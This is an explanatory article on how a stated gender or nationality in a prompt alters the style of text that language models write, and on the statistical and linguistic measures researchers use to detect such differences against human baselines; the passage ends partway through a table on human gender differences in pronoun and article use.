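# How a stated gender or nationality changes the style of text written by language models

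## What it means to give a model a writer's gender or nationality

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written request, called a prompt. People use these models, mostly through chatbots like ChatGPT, to write cover letters, essays, emails and stories, and many of them mention in passing who they are. Mentioning this may change the facts and themes in the model's answer, as well as its wording, its formality or the order of its parts.

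A user could ask a model for the same cover letter in three ways. The first request is "Write a cover letter for a job as a laboratory technician." The second adds "I am a woman", and the third instead adds "I am from South Korea". The second letter might contain warmer adjectives or more exclamation marks than the first, and the third might open more deferentially or include a paragraph on moving abroad. Or the three letters might differ no more than three answers to the first request would. Researchers call such requests paired prompts. They are identical except for the information about the writer, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from that information.

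The first letter, written without a stated identity, shows the model's default style. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023), a study of how models imitate members of social groups, cites earlier evidence that models lean towards Western, white and masculine perspectives when the prompt specifies no identity. If the second letter differs from the first, one possible reason is that the model had already written the first from a man's perspective.

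### Style, register, structure and content

Content is what a writer expresses, and style is how they express it through word choice, sentence form, tone and punctuation. "I would be glad to discuss my experience" and "Happy to chat about what I've done" have nearly the same content but different styles. Structure is a text's parts, their order, its paragraphing and its line of argument or narrative. Register is the variety of language suited to a situation, such as a formal letter or a chat between friends.

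In *Register, Genre, and Style*, the linguists Biber and Conrad explain the features of a register by the functions they serve. Friends in conversation address each other and discuss their own lives, so they often use "I" and "you" and ask questions. A news reporter isn't talking with a particular person and does this much less. Both use pronouns and nouns, but at different rates, so a researcher needs to measure rates across many texts to show that a model has changed register. A single phrase such as "I'd love to" is weak evidence.

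Biber and Conrad also distinguish registers, which are used in particular situations, from dialects, which are used by particular groups of speakers, such as the people of a region, or women as against men. Gender and nationality are facts about the speaker, and the situation is the same in all three cover letters: an applicant is writing to an employer. If the letter turns chatty once the applicant mentions being a woman, a fact about the person has led the model to use language suited to a different situation. Nationality is less clear-cut, because employers in different countries may expect different letters, and the model may have assumed that the employer is Korean.

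Researchers who build language software use "style" more loosely. Yang and Carpuat observe in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) that the field treats formality and sentiment as styles, although formality is closer to register and sentiment arguably closer to content. Some definitions also include structure. *CoCoNUTS* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-written peer reviews, counts the order of arguments as part of style. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) reports that theorists do not agree on what separates registers from genres, or either from style. Two studies that both report a change of "style" may therefore have measured different things.

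Style and content are hard to separate in a university application essay. *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models* (2025) uses such essays to examine whom models write like and whether a prompt can change that. Suppose an applicant asks for an essay about perseverance, mentions a nationality, and receives a text that refers to "my immigrant parents". The content has changed, since the essay now makes a claim about the family, which may be false. If the essay now opens with the parents' journey, the structure has changed too. The register may not have changed, since this is still a personal essay for an admissions committee and its sentences may be as long and as formal as before. Yet a program that counts words will record more uses of "immigrant" and "parents", and a researcher could report that as a difference in word choice, which sounds like a difference in style.

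*Text Style Transfer* (2024) notes that some methods for altering style rely on the assumption that each word carries either style or content, not both. This works reasonably well for "immigrant", which can be treated as content, but not for "mum", which identifies a person and also marks the writer as informal and probably British.

### The people a cue can describe

A demographic cue is anything in a prompt that indicates a person's gender, nationality or other group membership. *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification* (Dinan, Fan and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three people whose gender can affect a piece of language: the speaker, the person spoken to and the person spoken about. Chatbots add a fourth, because the user who types a request need not be the writer whose voice the text adopts. For example, a male user may ask for a letter in the voice of a grandmother from Lagos,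 who is then the assigned writer.

In a footnote to *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI imagine Lakisha using a chatbot to write a reference letter for Emily, who wants a job at Harvard. Lakisha is both the user and the writer, since the letter goes out in her name. Someone at Harvard is the reader, and Emily is the person written about.

A speaker's gender and the gender of the person spoken about leave different traces in language. Dinan and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to recognise the gender of a speaker. It was right about 78% of the time for speakers and 47% of the time for people spoken about, no better than always guessing "man". A classifier trained on people spoken about was right 68% of the time for speakers, so the traces partly overlap.

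How a stated identity changes a writer's style is a question about the assigned writer and the user. Much well-known work on bias concerns the person written about, including the studies of recommendation letters by Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, and by Kaplan (2024), in *What’s in a Name?*

Researchers assign a model a gender or nationality with a persona prompt, which tells it to write as a member of a stated group. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, reviewed prompts from 47 papers and found three common formats: direct ("You are a Hispanic woman"), third-person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), and a mock interview in which the persona answers a question about gender or race. In an identity prompt, users state their own group and ask the model to write for them. Someone who writes a persona prompt is asking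 for the group to affect the writing, while a user who writes "I am a woman from Nigeria, write my cover letter" may want that or may only be supplying facts for the letter.

Cues also differ in whether they name a group explicitly, as in "I am a woman", or suggest it implicitly, for example through a first name or the way the user phrases a request. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses constructed conversations in which users mention foods, hobbies or cultural references but never name their race, gender or age.

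The two kinds of cue can have different effects. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama-3.1 8B and OLMo2-7B, for advice on health, pay and law. They signalled the user's race by a first name, dialect, earlier conversation or a plain statement. For each prompt, they measured how much each cue changed the answer compared with no cue, then correlated these changes between cues. A correlation of 1 would mean that two cues changed the answers in the same pattern. The correlation averaged about 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same race and about 0.98 between Black and white users signalled by the same kind of cue, so the changes depended more on how race was signalled than on which race it was. Every answer was a yes, a no or a number, so the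 experiment applies to style only by analogy, but it is a good reason not to assume that a result for "I am a woman" also holds for a user called Emily.

### How one word about the writer can change the rest

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Given the prompt and the answer so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually by a weighted lottery, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If *c* is the prompt and *w*₁, *w*₂, …, *w*ₙ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

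P(*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ | *c*) = P(*w*₁ | *c*) × P(*w*₂ | *c*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *c*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁)

A language model chooses each token based on the prompt and the tokens already written, so a word about the writer can affect every choice both directly and through earlier choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain request for a job application letter leads the model to begin 70 letters out of 100 with "I am writing to apply" and 30 with "I am excited to apply", and that adding "I am a woman" changes these figures to 60 and 40. A letter that begins with "excited" is more likely to use "passionate" and "thrilled" later. A modest shift in the opening words can therefore become a visible difference in tone by the end of the page, even if the stated gender has no direct effect on the later words.

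The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, the model predicts each next token in a vast quantity of raw text from the web, books and other sources. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. The resulting model continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer requests. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer, partly by example and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards such answers.

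Eloundou and colleagues illustrate what the second stage can do. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model, the question "What is 44:4" together with a user's name. Before reinforcement learning, the model's answer to "Melissa" was about a ratio of adults to infants, and its answer to "Anthony" was about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model's answer to both was that 44 divided by 4 equals 11. The researchers note that one pair of answers proves nothing, but across four models and a range of tasks they measured harmful gender stereotypes at rates roughly 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning than before it.

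Neither pretraining nor post-training gives the model a direct record of how women or Koreans write. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argue that text from the web rarely comes with its author's identity attached. A passage containing the words "a Korean woman" is often about Korean women and may well have been written by someone else. A model trained on such passages may respond to the cue with what outsiders write about the group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes how post-training can also narrow a model's range of answers until a group appears one-dimensional. Post-training may therefore remove crude stereotypes while making the members of a group sound more alike.

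### Four readings of a difference

Suppose the letters contain two more exclamation marks per thousand words when the stated writer is a woman than when the stated writer is a man. This difference might accurately reflect how women and men write, exaggerate a real difference, reproduce a stereotype with no basis in real writing, or be random variation.

Language models choose tokens partly at random, so two answers to the same prompt differ, and researchers therefore compare many answers to each version of a prompt. Models also react to trivial changes in wording, and repetition does not remove this effect. Eloundou and colleagues asked ChatGPT for 5 projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. The mix of educational and engineering answers varied with the user's name, but it became the same for both names when the researchers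 replaced "5" with "some". A difference that depends on such a detail applies only to that prompt. To guard against this, researchers can vary the wording and add a comparison in which the extra words reveal nothing about identity, as *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* does with its neutral conversations.

If the difference survives, only a comparison with texts by real people can show which of the other readings is right. If real women also use two more exclamation marks per thousand words than real men, the model has reproduced the gap. If the real gap is half a mark, the model has exaggerated it fourfold. If there is no gap, or men use more, the model has followed a stereotype. Cheng and colleagues use "caricature" for the exaggeration of traits that really distinguish a subject, and they exclude complete distortions. They use "stereotype" for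 any generalisation about a social category, so a stereotype in their sense may contain some truth.

Women vary in how they write, and some never use an exclamation mark. A model that gives every woman the average number of exclamation marks reproduces the average difference between women and men but misrepresents individual women. Wang and colleagues call this loss of variety "flattening" and trace it to a training objective that rewards the likeliest text.

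### When a difference is a bias

Some researchers, including Dinan and colleagues, explicitly call any statistical difference between groups a bias. In everyday use the word is a criticism, and a difference deserves it only if the user did not ask for it, it misrepresents how the group writes, or it does harm. A difference can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. A user may request a comic exaggeration, which is deliberately inaccurate. A model may hedge a woman's claims exactly as often as real women do, and the hedging may still keep her from getting an interview.

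Whether a difference is welcome also depends on the task. Tonneau and colleagues call a difference bias only when group membership should not affect the answer, as with what salary someone with given qualifications should ask for. Lutz and colleagues expect simulated survey answers to vary by group because real opinions do. They don't expect the same of self-descriptions, because they find little evidence that real people's self-descriptions differ by race and gender alone.

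There is a reasonable case for adaptation. Eloundou and colleagues note that it may serve users better on average in some contexts, and a person who states a nationality may well want a letter that sounds natural in that country. A model that doesn't adapt still gives everyone its default style, which already resembles some groups' writing more than others'.

One objection to giving a model a writer's gender or nationality is that a group label reveals little about an individual. Eloundou and colleagues point out that a name is not reliable evidence of a user's gender or race. An explicit statement removes that doubt, but it still does not show how a particular woman writes. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) argues that one person's behaviour varies with context and that a fixed identity cannot reproduce this variation, however detailed the prompt. Wang and colleagues add that prompting by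 identity treats gender or race as the source of differences between people, which can reinforce the belief that it is. Across hundreds of millions of users, small shifts in style may also reinforce a stereotype that no single user could notice.

On balance, the objections apply more strongly to unrequested changes of style than to requested ones. Even when users want a text to sound like themselves, their own earlier writing is usually better evidence than their gender or nationality. Yang and Carpuat had small Llama models rewrite passages to match a sample text, an approach meant for users who recognise the style they want but cannot describe it. Such a sample reflects one person's habits, and the prompt need not mention gender or nationality.

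## How differences in style are measured

A language model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a researcher needs many answers to test whether adding "I am a woman" to the prompt changes the model's style. The researcher also needs a measure that turns some part of style into a number. No measure covers all of style, and most are also affected by differences in content.

### One experiment from prompt to result

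Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a stated gender changes how formal cover letters are. (All numbers here are invented.) The researcher collects 40 job advertisements and writes four requests for each. One contains nothing about the writer, and the others add "I am a woman", "I am a man" or "I am left-handed". The letters for left-handed applicants are the neutral comparison. The model writes 20 letters for each request, 3,200 in total.

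A program then gives each letter a formality score. Suppose the scores of letters written for the same request have a standard deviation, or typical distance from their average, of 6 points. If the researcher compared one letter for a woman with one for a man, the difference would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 8.5 points (6 × √2), so a true difference of 2 points would be too small to detect. Comparing the averages of 20 letters for each gender would reduce that standard deviation to about 1.9 points (6 × √(2/20)), and averaging over 40 jobs would reduce it further.

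Some researchers avoid the randomness by setting a model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses tokens, to zero. The model then writes nearly the same letter every time, whereas users of ordinary chatbots would receive many different ones. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) tested 16 models, several of them at temperatures of both 0 and 1, and found that temperature had no systematic effect on average style. A temperature of zero therefore need not distort the result, but a study that uses it needs more prompts, because each one supplies only one letter.

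For each job, the researcher subtracts the average score of the men's letters from that of the women's, which gives 40 differences. The test uses these differences rather than the 800 individual letters for each gender, because letters for the same job resemble one another and so aren't independent evidence. Suppose the 40 differences average −1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 3. The test statistic is 1.2 ÷ (3 ÷ √40), or about 2.5. If the stated gender had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 1.6% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 5%.

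The 5% threshold is too lenient for a researcher who tests many features. With 66 features and no real effect on any of them, about three would appear to differ by chance. If the features were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be about 97%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 ÷ 66, or about 0.0008, and the result for formality would no longer pass. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues applied this correction in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), which compared 66 features in human and model texts. Less strict methods, which limit the expected share of findings that are false, suit a first search. No method can correct for measures that a researcher tried but did not report.

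With enough texts, even a trivial difference can produce a small p-value. Reinhart and colleagues' main collection, with 8,290 sets of matched texts, was large enough for this to happen. Researchers therefore also report an effect size, such as Cohen's *d*, which for paired data is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. In the invented experiment, *d* is −1.2 ÷ 3 = −0.4. Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") 5.3 times as often as human writers, with a *d* of 1.38.

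### Readability, vocabulary and formality

The Flesch Reading Ease score measures how easy a text is to read from the length of its sentences and words:

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

Flesch's *How to Write Plain English* gives the example "John has a profound affection for Mary". The sentence has 7 words and 11 syllables, so its reading ease score is 206.8 − 7.1 − 132.9, or about 67, which counts as plain English. Comics average 92 and the *Harvard Law Review* averages 32.

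The Flesch reading ease score depends only on the length of words and sentences, so it stays the same if a sentence is shuffled into nonsense or a common word is replaced with a rare one that has as many syllables. Content affects the score too, since a letter about "electrophoresis" has longer words than one about "sales". Flesch counted a semicolon or a dash as the end of a sentence, so a program that doesn't will measure longer sentences in text that uses them and give it a lower score.

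Flesch reading ease scores in different languages are not comparable. *Validation of the German version of the Family Reported Outcome Measure (FROM-16)*, a paper on a medical questionnaire, gives both the English formula and the German one, which is 180 minus the average sentence length in words, minus 58.5 times the average number of syllables per word. A text with 15 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word would score about 48 by the English formula and 66 by the German one. This matters for studies of nationality in which the model answers in several languages.

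The type-token ratio measures how varied a text's vocabulary is by dividing the number of different words (types) by the total number of words (tokens, here meaning whole words). The ratio falls as a text gets longer, because writers repeat words. A letter might contain 70 different words in its first 100 and only 190 in its first 400, so the ratio drops from 0.70 to 0.48 with no change of style. If a model writes longer letters for women than for men, the vocabulary in the women's letters will look poorer even if it is just as varied.

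Model and human texts often differ in length, which affects measures of vocabulary. In *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?* (2025), the model texts averaged 466 words, 249 of them distinct, and the human texts averaged 273 words, 131 of them distinct. The ratios of distinct words to total words are about 0.53 and 0.48. This ratio tends to fall as a text gets longer, so these figures understate how much more varied the vocabulary of the model texts was.

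One remedy is to calculate the ratio in a window of fixed length and average it as the window moves through the text. Another is the Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD), which *PSI-Bench* (2026) uses to evaluate simulated patients with depression. A program reads through the text until the ratio falls to 0.72, marks the end of a stretch, and starts again. The score is the average length of these stretches, calculated once forwards and once backwards:

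MTLD = ½ × (*N* ÷ *k*₁ + *N* ÷ *k*₂)

Here *N* is the number of words, and *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the numbers of stretches in the two directions. *PSI-Bench* applies the measure only to texts of at least 100 words, because the measure is unstable for shorter texts. Neither remedy separates style from content. For example, a letter that lists ten laboratory techniques has a varied vocabulary regardless of who wrote it.

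For formality, Heylighen and Dewaele (1995), in *Measuring formality through word frequencies*, proposed a score based on word classes:

F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) ÷ 2

Each term is a percentage of all the words in the text. The measure is based on the idea that formal language depends little on context. A reader can understand "the committee" without knowing the situation, but not "they" or "now".

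Two invented emails of 20 words each show how the score works. The formal one is "The committee has approved the proposal for the new laboratory. A copy of the signed contract is in the attachment." The informal one is "Hey, they approved it! We can finally build the new lab. I have attached the contract, so you can look."

| Word class | Formal email | Informal email |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 6 (30%) | 2 (10%) |
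| Adjectives | 2 (10%) | 1 (5%) |
| Prepositions | 3 (15%) | 0 |
| Articles | 6 (30%) | 2 (10%) |
| Pronouns | 0 | 5 (25%) |
| Verbs | 3 (15%) | 7 (35%) |
| Adverbs | 0 | 1 (5%) |
| Interjections | 0 | 1 (5%) |
| Conjunctions (not in the formula) | 0 | 1 (5%) |

The formal email scores (85 − 15 + 100) ÷ 2 = 85, and the informal one (25 − 70 + 100) ÷ 2 = 27.5. Real texts fall in a narrower range. In Heylighen and Dewaele's Dutch samples, newspapers score 68.1 and novels 52.5, while men's speech scores 41.6 and women's 38.7. The gap between the two genres is more than five times the gap between the genders. The two emails are also far too short for a real measurement, since a sample probably needs a few hundred words, according to the pair's later paper, *Variation in the contextuality of language*, as quoted on RDocumentation, a reference site for the programming language R.

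A polite sentence can have a low F. "I would be most grateful if you could reply" scores about 17, below the email that opens with "Hey", because it consists mostly of pronouns and verbs. A model that writes more deferentially for a certain nationality could therefore appear to write less formally. Content also affects F, so a list of qualifications raises the score because it contains many nouns.

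Models also raise F regardless of who the writer is. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with models contained 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. To isolate the effect of a stated identity, researchers therefore have to compare model texts with other model texts.

### Word lists and words that mark a group

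Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program popular with psychologists, contains lists of words in categories such as pronouns, positive emotion and family. It reports what percentage of a text's words belong to each category. If a 300-word letter contains six words from the list for positive emotion, the score is 2%.

LIWC's word counts are easy to repeat and explain, but they ignore context. "Not happy" raises the score for positive emotion, and a word with two meanings counts the same in both. Whether LIWC measures style depends on the category. Pronouns and articles occur in texts on every subject, so their rates mostly reflect style, while a higher score for "family" usually means that the text mentions relatives.

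A researcher who has no list in advance can look for the words that best separate two groups of texts. If a word occurs *a* times among the *A* words of the women's letters and *b* times among the *B* words of the men's, its log-odds ratio is

log [ (*a* ÷ (*A* − *a*)) ÷ (*b* ÷ (*B* − *b*)) ]

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "passionate" occurs 30 times per 10,000 words for women and 10 times for men. The log-odds ratio is 1.1, which means the odds are about three times as high for women. A word that occurs 3 times for women and once for men has the same ratio, but that difference could easily be chance. Researchers therefore divide the ratio by its standard error, roughly √(1/*a* + 1/*b*), where *a* and *b* are the word's two counts. The result is 3.0 for "passionate" and 1.0 for the rare word. Many researchers also add a small number of imaginary occurrences to every count so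 that rare words do not fill the top of the list.

One odd text can distort a word's measured frequency. Reinhart and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, a small open model from 2024, used the name "Deborah" 52 times as often as human writers, largely because a single text repeated it 308 times. Counting how many texts contain a word guards against this. GPT-4o used "tapestry" in 23% of its texts, which shows that the word is a real feature of its style.

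Log-odds tests also mix style and content completely, since "passionate" and "immigrant" could appear side by side in the results.

### Biber's grammatical dimensions

Douglas Biber developed a method in 1988 that relies mainly on grammar. He counted 67 features, such as past-tense verbs, contractions and passives, in texts from 23 registers. He then used a statistical technique called factor analysis to find which features tend to rise and fall together. Stories, for instance, contain many past-tense verbs and many third-person pronouns, while legal contracts contain few of either. Biber grouped the features into six dimensions and named each after what its features do in a text.

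| Dimension | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, as in conversation | Informational |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Reference that depends on the situation ("over there") | Explicit reference |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated while speaking | Planned and integrated |

Each feature has a loading on a dimension, which shows how closely the feature follows that dimension and in which direction. To score a new text, a program calculates how many standard deviations each feature is above or below a reference average. It then adds these values for features with positive loadings and subtracts them for features with negative loadings. For example, present-tense verbs have a positive loading on Dimension 1 and word length has a negative one. If a letter's rate of present-tense verbs is 1 standard deviation above average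 and its word length is half a standard deviation below, the two features add 1.5 points to its Dimension 1 score. Some researchers also weight each feature by its loading.

Grouping the features into dimensions reduces 67 tests to six and makes the result easier to interpret, because a description such as "more involved" is more informative than separate changes in verbs and word length. But the method cannot detect frequent use of a particular word such as "tapestry", most changes in punctuation, or a different order of paragraphs.

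The method also needs fairly long texts. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026) set a minimum of 400 tokens, which many cover letters would not reach. Rare features are especially hard to measure in short texts. *Interpretable Stylistic Variation in Human and LLM Writing* (Rallapalli, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that the five features models most underuse each occur only 0.2 to 1.2 times per 1,000 words in human writing. Any given one of these features would usually be absent from a 300-word letter.

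Biber's features measure how a text uses language more than what it is about, but content still affects them. For example, an application letter that describes a former job needs the past tense, which makes it score as more narrative.

Comparing function words such as "the", "of" and "not" also reduces the influence of topic. Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, used only the 27 most frequent words in their texts because nouns like "life" began to appear soon after. Such a short list separates authors surprisingly well, but it doesn't capture a writer's choice of adjectives.

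### Comparing whole texts

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a text. Researchers train the program that produces it to give similar lists to similar texts. The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) ÷ (|*u*| |*v*|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings, which are lists of numbers, is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. For the tiny embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction.

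Comparing the embeddings of two texts can detect differences that nobody thought to count, but a similarity of 0.96 does not show what those differences are. Ordinary embeddings mostly represent topic, so the embeddings of a letter that mentions Seoul and one that mentions Leeds will differ even if the letters share a style. Some developers train style embeddings on pairs of texts with the same content and different styles, which reduces this problem but may not eliminate it.

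Another test is to train a classifier on some of the letters and measure how accurately it identifies which of the remaining ones the model wrote for women. Accuracy near 50% means the classifier found no usable difference. Letters for the same job must all go into either the training set or the test set, because otherwise the classifier may score higher by recognising the job.

Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier on Biber's features to identify whether a text was written by a human or by one of six models. It was right 66% of the time, against 14% for guessing, and most of its errors were between larger and smaller versions of the same model. Accuracy was typically 93 to 98% when the choice was between a human and a single model. Accuracy fell sharply on academic abstracts written by GPT-3.5, a different model in a different genre. A classifier's accuracy therefore applies to texts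 like those it was trained on.

High accuracy also does not mean that the styles are very different, because a classifier can achieve it from one small but perfectly consistent difference. If every letter for a woman contained "as a woman", a classifier could be right every time without learning anything about style. Removing such phrases helps, but subtler differences in content remain.

Classifiers can detect differences that don't show up in averages. Rallapalli and colleagues found that the type-token ratio was the most useful feature for recognising machine-written text, although its average was similar for models and human writers. The human ratios varied less. A stated nationality could likewise make letters more uniform without changing their average formality.

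Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two whole distributions, for example how often each word occurs in two sets of letters:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(*w*) log [P(*w*) ÷ Q(*w*)]

P(*w*) and Q(*w*) are the proportions of word *w* in the two sets, and the sum runs over all words. The result is zero if the distributions are identical. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result. It is infinite if a word in the first set never occurs in the second, so researchers usually adjust the zero counts. The measure reflects content as much as style when it compares words, but mostly style when it compares grammatical features.

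Nieth and colleagues prefer maximum mean discrepancy, a measure that does not require them to estimate the distributions first. It adds the average similarity among texts in one set to the average similarity among texts in the other, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. Because the measure yields one overall distance, they still had to examine individual features to find out what had changed.

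Finally, a researcher can ask another language model to score each letter, for instance by rating its warmth from 1 to 7. This is the easiest way to measure qualities with no obvious formula, such as deference or confidence. But the scoring model may have the same stereotypes as the model under test and rate identical sentences as warmer when the letter indicates that a woman wrote them. The researcher should remove names and statements of identity, present the letters in random order, and compare a sample of the scores with human ratings. Even so, a letter about volunteering may score high for warmth because of its subject. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) benchmarks both style embeddings and model judges. Because these methods are so different, using both on the same letters is a sensible check.

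### How much genre, model and prompt matter

Several large comparisons have used Biber's features to examine what affects the style of model-written text. None varied the writer's gender or nationality, but they show which other influences a study of either must control for.

Rallapalli and colleagues analysed 467,985 texts in eight genres, from recipes to news, written by humans and 11 models ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They averaged 67 stylistic features for each of the 96 combinations of genre and source, then compressed the averages into two dimensions to plot them. Averages for the same genre lay close together, so genre mattered more than source. Within a genre, the choice of model generally mattered more than the method of picking tokens. These conclusions rest on the plots, and the paper does not calculate what share of the variation each influence explains.

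Models do not adapt to genre as fully as people do. In 2023, Dentella and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write college essays and Wikipedia entries on 50 topics each. On their main measure of function words, the human essays differed clearly from the human entries, but the model's essays did not differ clearly from its entries (p = 0.70). With a differently worded prompt, the model's essays and entries did differ (p < 0.001), though less than the human ones. The prompt that produced no difference asked for 1,000 words and, for the essays, told the model to "pretend to be a college student", so it is unclear which part of the prompt was responsible.

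The effect of model choice also varies by genre. Nieth and colleagues compared seven open models with human writers in five registers, using 600 texts for each. Every model was further from the human texts than two human samples were from each other. The Qwen 3 models came closest in conversation, fiction and news, and Apertus 70B in academic writing and how-to articles. Models also have recognisably different styles within a single genre. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), reviews by six models formed separate clusters.

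Nieth and colleagues also varied the order, tone and formality of their conversation prompts. The distances from human speech shifted, but the models' ranking stayed the same, and the correlation between any two wordings was at least 0.985. Larger changes to a prompt can have a larger effect. Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 either a brief instruction to continue a text or the long set of background instructions that ChatGPT used in 2023. With the long instructions, its style was closer to GPT-4's than to its own style with the brief instruction. An identity prompt adds only a few words, but they may lead a model to adopt a different persona, so the effect could be small, as in the first study, or large, as in the second.

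On this evidence, genre usually has the largest effect on style, followed by the model, while the effect of the prompt ranges from slight to very large. A study that tests only cover letters therefore can't support conclusions about other genres. When Milička and colleagues compared two versions of GPT-3.5, fiction differed strongly between the versions on the first two dimensions, while news and academic texts barely differed. Similarly, a stated gender could change the style of stories but not of business letters.

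A single-genre study also cannot easily distinguish a change in personal style from a change in genre. If a model responds to "I am from Nigeria" with a letter that reads like a memoir, dozens of grammatical features will change together because the genre has changed. Testing several genres and reporting each separately shows whether a change appears in more than one of them.

### The gap ratio

The gap ratio measures how far a model exaggerates. It divides the difference between two groups in the model's texts by the human baseline, which is the same difference in texts by real members of those groups:

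gap ratio = (model average for group A − model average for group B) ÷ (human average for group A − human average for group B)

Suppose real women's cover letters have an average formality score of 58 and real men's 60, a gap of −2. The table shows what different results from a model would mean. All the numbers are invented.

| Model's score for women | Model's score for men | Model gap | Gap ratio | Meaning |
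|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 60 | −5 | 2.5 | Exaggerates the human gap |
| 62 | 64 | −2 | 1 | Matches it |
| 59 | 60 | −1 | 0.5 | Understates it |
| 61 | 60 | +1 | −0.5 | Reverses it |

In the second row, the gap ratio is 1 even though the model writes more formally than people do for both groups. The ratio measures only the distance between groups, so a model can match that distance exactly without writing like either group.

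The human gap is an estimate. If its true value could plausibly lie anywhere between −1 and −3, a model gap of −5 is 1.7 to 5 times as large. The model still exaggerates the gap, but it is unclear by how much.

When the human gap is close to zero, the ratio of the model gap to the human gap becomes meaningless. Suppose real women score 59.9 and real men 60.0, with a margin of error of half a point, and the model gap is −2. The ratio is 20, so the model appears to greatly exaggerate the human difference. If a slightly different sample of people had given women 60.1, the ratio would have been −20, and the same model letters would have appeared to reverse the difference and greatly enlarge it. In such cases, researchers should report the two gaps with their margins of error instead of the ratio. Here, the gap is about 2 points in the model's letters and undetectable in the human ones.

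## How far real writers differ by gender and nationality

A gap ratio is only as reliable as its human baseline. For decades, linguists have compared word counts in English texts by the writer's gender. The average differences are mostly small and vary with the kind of text. Most of the evidence on nationality concerns the writer's first language, which a statement like "I am from Nigeria" does not identify.

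### Pronouns and determiners

Argamon, Koppel and colleagues (2003), in *Gender, Genre, and Writing Style in Formal Written Texts*, compared 604 documents from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. The documents averaged 42,000 words and comprised 246 works of fiction and 358 of nonfiction, with equal numbers by women and men in each genre. Women used more pronouns, while men used more determiners (words that introduce a noun, such as "the", "a" and "that") and more nouns followed by "of", as in "garden of roses". Women and men used almost the same total number of nouns and pronouns. Writers use a pronoun when they expect the reader to know who or what is meant, and a determiner and noun to specify it. The researchers therefore placed women's writing nearer the "involved" end of Biber's first dimension and men's nearer the "informational" end.

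Part of the pronoun gap is a difference in content. In fiction, women used forms of "she" 334 times per 10,000 words and men 154 times, because the women wrote more about female characters. Men used more "he", "we" and "they", so the gap for all personal pronouns together is smaller. In nonfiction, "I" and "you" account for more of the difference. Women used forms of "I" 99 times per 10,000 words and men 45 times, which is closer to a difference of style.

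In *Gender Differences in Language Use* (2008), Newman, Groom and colleagues analysed more than 14,000 texts from 70 studies. In Language Log's *The and a sex* (2009), the linguist Mark Liberman checked two of their results against transcripts of American telephone calls. The table gives rates per 100 words, and a positive *d* means that women used the feature more. The *d* values for the British texts are calculated from the standard errors that Argamon and colleagues published.

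| Texts | Feature | Women | Men | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British fiction | Pronouns | 9.8 | 8.6 | 0.59 |
| British fiction | Determiners | 9.1 | 10.4 | −1.03 |
| British nonfiction | Pronouns | 3.9 | 2.8 | 0.51 |
| British nonfiction | Determiners | 11.5 | 12.5 | −0.67 |
| Texts from 70 studies | Pronouns | 14.2 | 12.7 | 0.36 |
| Texts from 70 studies | Articles | 6.0 | 6.7 | −0.24 |
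| Telephone calls | Pronouns | 16.2 | 15.5 | 0.27 |
| Telephone calls | Articles | 4.5 | 4.9 | −0.34 |

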